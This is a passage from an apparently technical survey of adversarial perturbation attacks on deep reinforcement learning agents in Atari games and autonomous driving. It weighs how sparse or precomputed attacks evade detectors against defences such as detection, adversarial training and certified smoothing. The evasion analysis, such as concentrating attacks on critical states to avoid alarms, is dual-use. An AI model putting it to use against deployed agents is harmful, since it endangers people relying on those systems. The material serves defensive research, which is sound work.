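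Recall was low in some Freeway episodes where the attack changed few actions, sometimes only 20% to 30% of them. Of the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that a sparse attack is harder to detect. But the perturbations in those episodes were frequent and mostly failed to change the action, and in at least one of the three cases the return stayed high. A well-timed attack also changes few actions but does serious damage, so the Freeway result is only indirect evidence about it. Tekgul's team designed AD³ for attacks that continue throughout an episode and left attacks on a few states to future work.

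### How the number of attacked steps affects detection

An attack on fewer steps should be harder to notice because a detector has fewer chances to flag it. Suppose a detector flags each attacked step with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance of at least one flag after k attacked steps is then 1 − 0.7^k, which is 51% for two steps and almost 100% for a hundred.

This makes detection look easier than it is, because the detector also flags some clean steps. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a clean episode of 400 steps produces four false alarms on average, and 98% of clean episodes produce at least one. The defender can't treat a single flag as proof of an attack. One solution is to raise an alarm only after ten flags in an episode, which happens in fewer than 1% of clean episodes:

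| Attacked steps out of 400 | Chance of flagging at least one attacked step | Average flags, including false alarms | Chance of ten or more flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4.0 | Under 1% |
| 2 | 51% | 4.6 | Under 2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 9.8 | About 50% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 33 | Almost 100% |

With false alarms taken into account, this detector can barely detect two attacks, and the adversary has to attack about 20 steps before the chance of an alarm reaches 50%. The claim by Lin's and Sun's teams is therefore plausible for detectors that make many mistakes on individual steps. If a detector flagged 95% of attacked steps and almost no clean ones, attacking less often would do little to help the adversary avoid detection.

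Independence is a doubtful assumption. Consecutive frames look alike, so a detector that misses a perturbation on one frame will probably miss a similar one on the next. In the extreme case, ten consecutive attacked steps are either all flagged or all missed, and the chance of a flag is 30% instead of 97%. False alarms probably cluster too, for instance when the agent enters an unfamiliar part of the game. The 0.3 probability would also vary from step to step, as D varies with the preference gap.

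Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, derive a more general relationship between attack rate and detection. Their adversary replaces the sensor readings with fake ones generated from its own imperfect model of the system. At each step, the detector compares the agent's learned Q-value with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It averages the differences for each state-action pair. Without an attack, these averages end up close to zero if the Q-values are accurate, but under attack they drift away from zero.

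If the adversary attacks a fraction ν of the time, its effect on the averages shrinks in proportion to ν. The detector is then certain, with a probability approaching 1 as the episode gets longer, to catch the attack without false alarms if

$$\nu\,\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\,\bar\epsilon$$

Here Φ_min is the smallest drift that a constant attack would cause, and ε̄ is an upper limit on the error in the agent's Q-values. If a constant attack would exceed the right-hand side by a factor of ten, the guarantee covers attack rates above 10%. The rate of an attack on a fixed number of steps falls as the system keeps running, so eventually the guarantee no longer covers it.

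Rani and Franceschetti conclude that detection remains reliable under sporadic attacks, but this is true only when the inequality holds. They also use the overall attack rate, although the detector averages each combination of state and action separately. An adversary that concentrates on a few critical states might shift the averages there by much more than would be expected from ν. Their simulations covered only constant attacks on a random walk with 11 positions. These attacks replaced every reading, which is much cruder than making a small perturbation.

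### When an alarm comes too late

A correct alarm is useful only if the agent can still respond to it. In TORCS, Sun's team caused a crash with one wrong steering command. AD³ ignores the first 400 steps of a Pong game, which is as long as an entire drive in those TORCS tests, so with the same setting it would miss the whole drive. A detector that checks each observation before the agent acts on it could in principle prevent the first wrong action.

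Tekgul and colleagues propose suspending the episode when the alarm goes off, which isn't possible for a car in moving traffic. In their Pong tests, suspending episodes reduced the share of games that a DQN agent lost under attack from 100% to zero, but only because they don't count a suspended game as a loss.

Ignoring a flagged observation is not always possible either. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, this suits tasks in which the agent doesn't have to act on every observation. Otherwise the agent needs a replacement, such as the predicted frame. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) instead try to remove the perturbation from the flagged observation. Against four kinds of attack on continuous-control agents, this worked about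 as well as the best adversarial training and didn't require running the agent under attack to collect training data.

How the defender responds to an alarm also determines how many false alarms it can accept. In each episode, replacing four clean observations with good predictions might do no harm, but four unnecessary emergency stops would make a car unusable.

In some tasks the damage develops slowly enough that the agent could still recover. Xiong and Chang count a car's collisions for some steps after an attack, and an alarm during those steps might give the car time to brake.

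### Saving computation does not require a sparse schedule

Attacking fewer steps saves computation if each perturbation is slow to compute. Kos and Song reduced this computation by reusing each perturbation on the next nine frames. Tekgul's team later computed a single perturbation in advance and used it on every observation.

The adversary needs the victim's network and a recording of one episode to compute the perturbation. It selects the states in which the victim's softmaxed Q-values vary more than average, which is a variant of the preference-gap rule. It then searches for a single perturbation that changes the victim's action in at least 95% of those states. The adversary uses the timing rule to choose examples for the search but applies the resulting perturbation at every step.

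The following times are for the version of this method called UAP-S. The time available is what remains of each frame after the victim has evaluated its network and acted:

| Victim and task | Time available per frame | New FGSM perturbation | Applying the reused perturbation | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 16.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 0.027 ms | 36 s |
| PPO, Pong | 15.7 ms | 2.1 ms | 0.027 ms | 42 s |
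| A2C, Pong | 15.7 ms | 2.1 ms | 0.027 ms | 11 s |
| PPO, Walker2d | 7.9 ms | 0.31 ms | 0.029 ms | 9 s |
| PPO, Humanoid | 7.9 ms | 0.35 ms | 0.024 ms | 36 s |

Applying the reused perturbation at all 1,250 steps of a Pong game would take about 34 milliseconds, the same as computing 26 FGSM perturbations. A sparse attack that uses a threshold rule could be slower than this uniform attack, because the rule has to evaluate the victim's network at every step. The DQN agent took roughly 0.4 milliseconds to evaluate its network and act, more than ten times as long as applying the reused perturbation once.

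Preparing the perturbation takes as much computation as about 28,000 FGSM perturbations, or 22 games, but the adversary can do it before the attack. In Pong, Breakout and Freeway, the perturbation cut the return of all three kinds of agent by more than half when the limit on the change to each pixel was 0.004 or higher.

Attacking fewer steps still saves computing time with Carlini and Wagner's method, which Lin's and Sun's teams used. But an adversary could instead save time by choosing a faster method. Ali and colleagues attack every step with a gradient method that they report is nine times faster than Carlini and Wagner's.

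### Training an agent against a few attacks

Fan and colleagues argue that their expert-guided attack on driving agents also helps defenders train robust agents more efficiently, because the adversary has to compute fewer perturbations.

Training against small perturbations at every step can protect an agent well against perturbations up to a certain size. Tekgul and colleagues tested DQN agents trained with SA-MDP, a method that discourages the policy from changing when the observation changes slightly. Training limited perturbations to 1/255 per pixel, or about 0.004. In Pong, the agent scored 21 under all five attacks with perturbations of 0.01. At 0.02, its average score fell to between −14.6 and −21.

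Better timing would not help an adversary whose perturbations are too small to change any of the agent's actions. If the perturbations were slightly larger, the adversary might need to attack only a few steps. The tests used sustained attacks, so they don't show how many steps it would need.

Most adversarial training, including that in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, puts no limit on the number of attacked steps. Wei and colleagues argue that training against constant attacks makes a driving agent too cautious, because the danger is concentrated in a few moments. They wrote in January 2026 that defences against well-timed sparse attacks were "largely unexplored", and proposed one called CARRL (criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning).

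CARRL trains a driving agent and a budget-limited adversary together. As in *Less is More*, the adversary earns reward only for collisions, so it gets no reward for merely slowing the car down.

A sparse adversary produces few examples for the agent to learn from. With three attacks in a 30-step episode, 90% of the steps are clean. Wei's team therefore store clean and attacked steps separately, so that they can use more attacked ones in training. They also limit how far the agent's action probabilities may shift when the adversary perturbs an observation:

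$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s_t)\big) \;\middle|\; x_t = 1\right] \le \epsilon_{\text{def}}$$

Here s̃ is the perturbed observation, and x equals 1 at attacked steps. Clean steps always have a divergence of zero, so including them would lower the average and make the limit too easy to meet.

With default traffic and perturbation size, the trained agent crashed in 3.67% of episodes, 46.1% less often than the baselines. Across all the tests, its collision rate was at least 22.66% lower than those of the best existing methods. Under constant attacks, it reached its destination as often as agents trained by those methods and had 26.83% fewer collisions. This suggests that an agent trained against a few well-chosen attacks can also be robust to frequent ones.

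However, the agent has faced only adversaries trained alongside it. A stricter test is to freeze the agent after training and train a new adversary against it, since the new adversary may find different critical moments to attack.

### Guarantees for a whole episode

A test can show only that particular attacks failed. Some defences instead come with a proof that no attack within a given limit can reduce the return below a certain level. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit the combined size of all the perturbations in an episode:

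$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B$$

The adversary can divide the total B between steps however it likes. The defence, policy smoothing, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. If the noisy agent succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks it, for example in winning a point of Pong, then under any attack within the limit it succeeds with a probability of at least

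$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Intuitively, the noise hides the perturbation, and the larger B is compared with σ, the less the noise can hide.

One perturbation of length 1, four of length 0.5 and a hundred of length 0.1 all give B = 1, so the guarantee is the same for all three. If the size of each perturbation is fixed, though, every additional attack weakens the guarantee. With K perturbations of length b, B is b√K. For an agent that normally succeeds 99% of the time, with b at a fifth of σ, the guarantee is:

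| Attacked steps | B/σ | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 97% |
| 25 | 1 | 91% |
| 100 | 2 | 63% |
| 1,250 | 7.1 | Practically 0 |

By this measure, an attack on fewer steps is easier to defend against, unless the adversary makes each perturbation larger to compensate.

In the worst case that Kumar's team construct, the adversary uses all of B on a single number in the first observation. This case proves that the guarantee cannot be improved without further assumptions about the task. The constructed task is artificial and its result depends on that one number, so it doesn't show that the first step is the best one to attack in Pong.

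How the perturbations are added up also matters. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a general p-norm over the whole episode. With p = 2, as in Kumar's limit, a limit of 1 allows a hundred perturbations of size 0.1, but with p = 1 it allows only ten. In both cases, it allows a single perturbation of size 1.

Kumar's team calculated guarantees for Cartpole, Mountain Car, Freeway and a single point of Pong, running 10,000 episodes for each, and compared them with the returns of undefended agents under attack. Against DQN agents, the adversary saved its budget by attacking only when the wrong action had a much lower Q-value than the best one. In Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agent's guaranteed return against any attack was higher than the undefended agent's actual return under this attack. However, the guarantees did not scale to a full game of Pong,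 a serious limitation for tasks with long episodes.

### Guarantees for a single observation

Other methods calculate a safe radius for each observation. In *CROP* (2021), a perturbation at step t doesn't change the agent's action if it is smaller than the radius r_t. If every perturbation is smaller than the smallest radius in the episode, no action changes, and in a deterministic environment the return stays the same too.

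This guarantee can hold against many small perturbations but fail against a few large ones. Suppose the radii in a four-step episode are 0.5, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.3. Perturbations of 0.04 at every step have no effect, even in a longer episode with similar radii. A single perturbation of 0.1 at the third step may change the action, and the simple guarantee for the return then fails.

Kumar and colleagues object that this may happen at a step where the action hardly matters. *CROP* partly answers this objection by working out which actions become possible at each step as the perturbations grow, and using them to calculate a lower bound on the return. It also offers a bound based on smoothing the whole episode at once, which is more efficient to compute but looser.

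A limit of K attacked steps could strengthen both kinds of guarantee. For policy smoothing, it caps B at b√K. For guarantees based on single observations, at most K actions could change directly, so the defender would have far fewer possible episodes to check.
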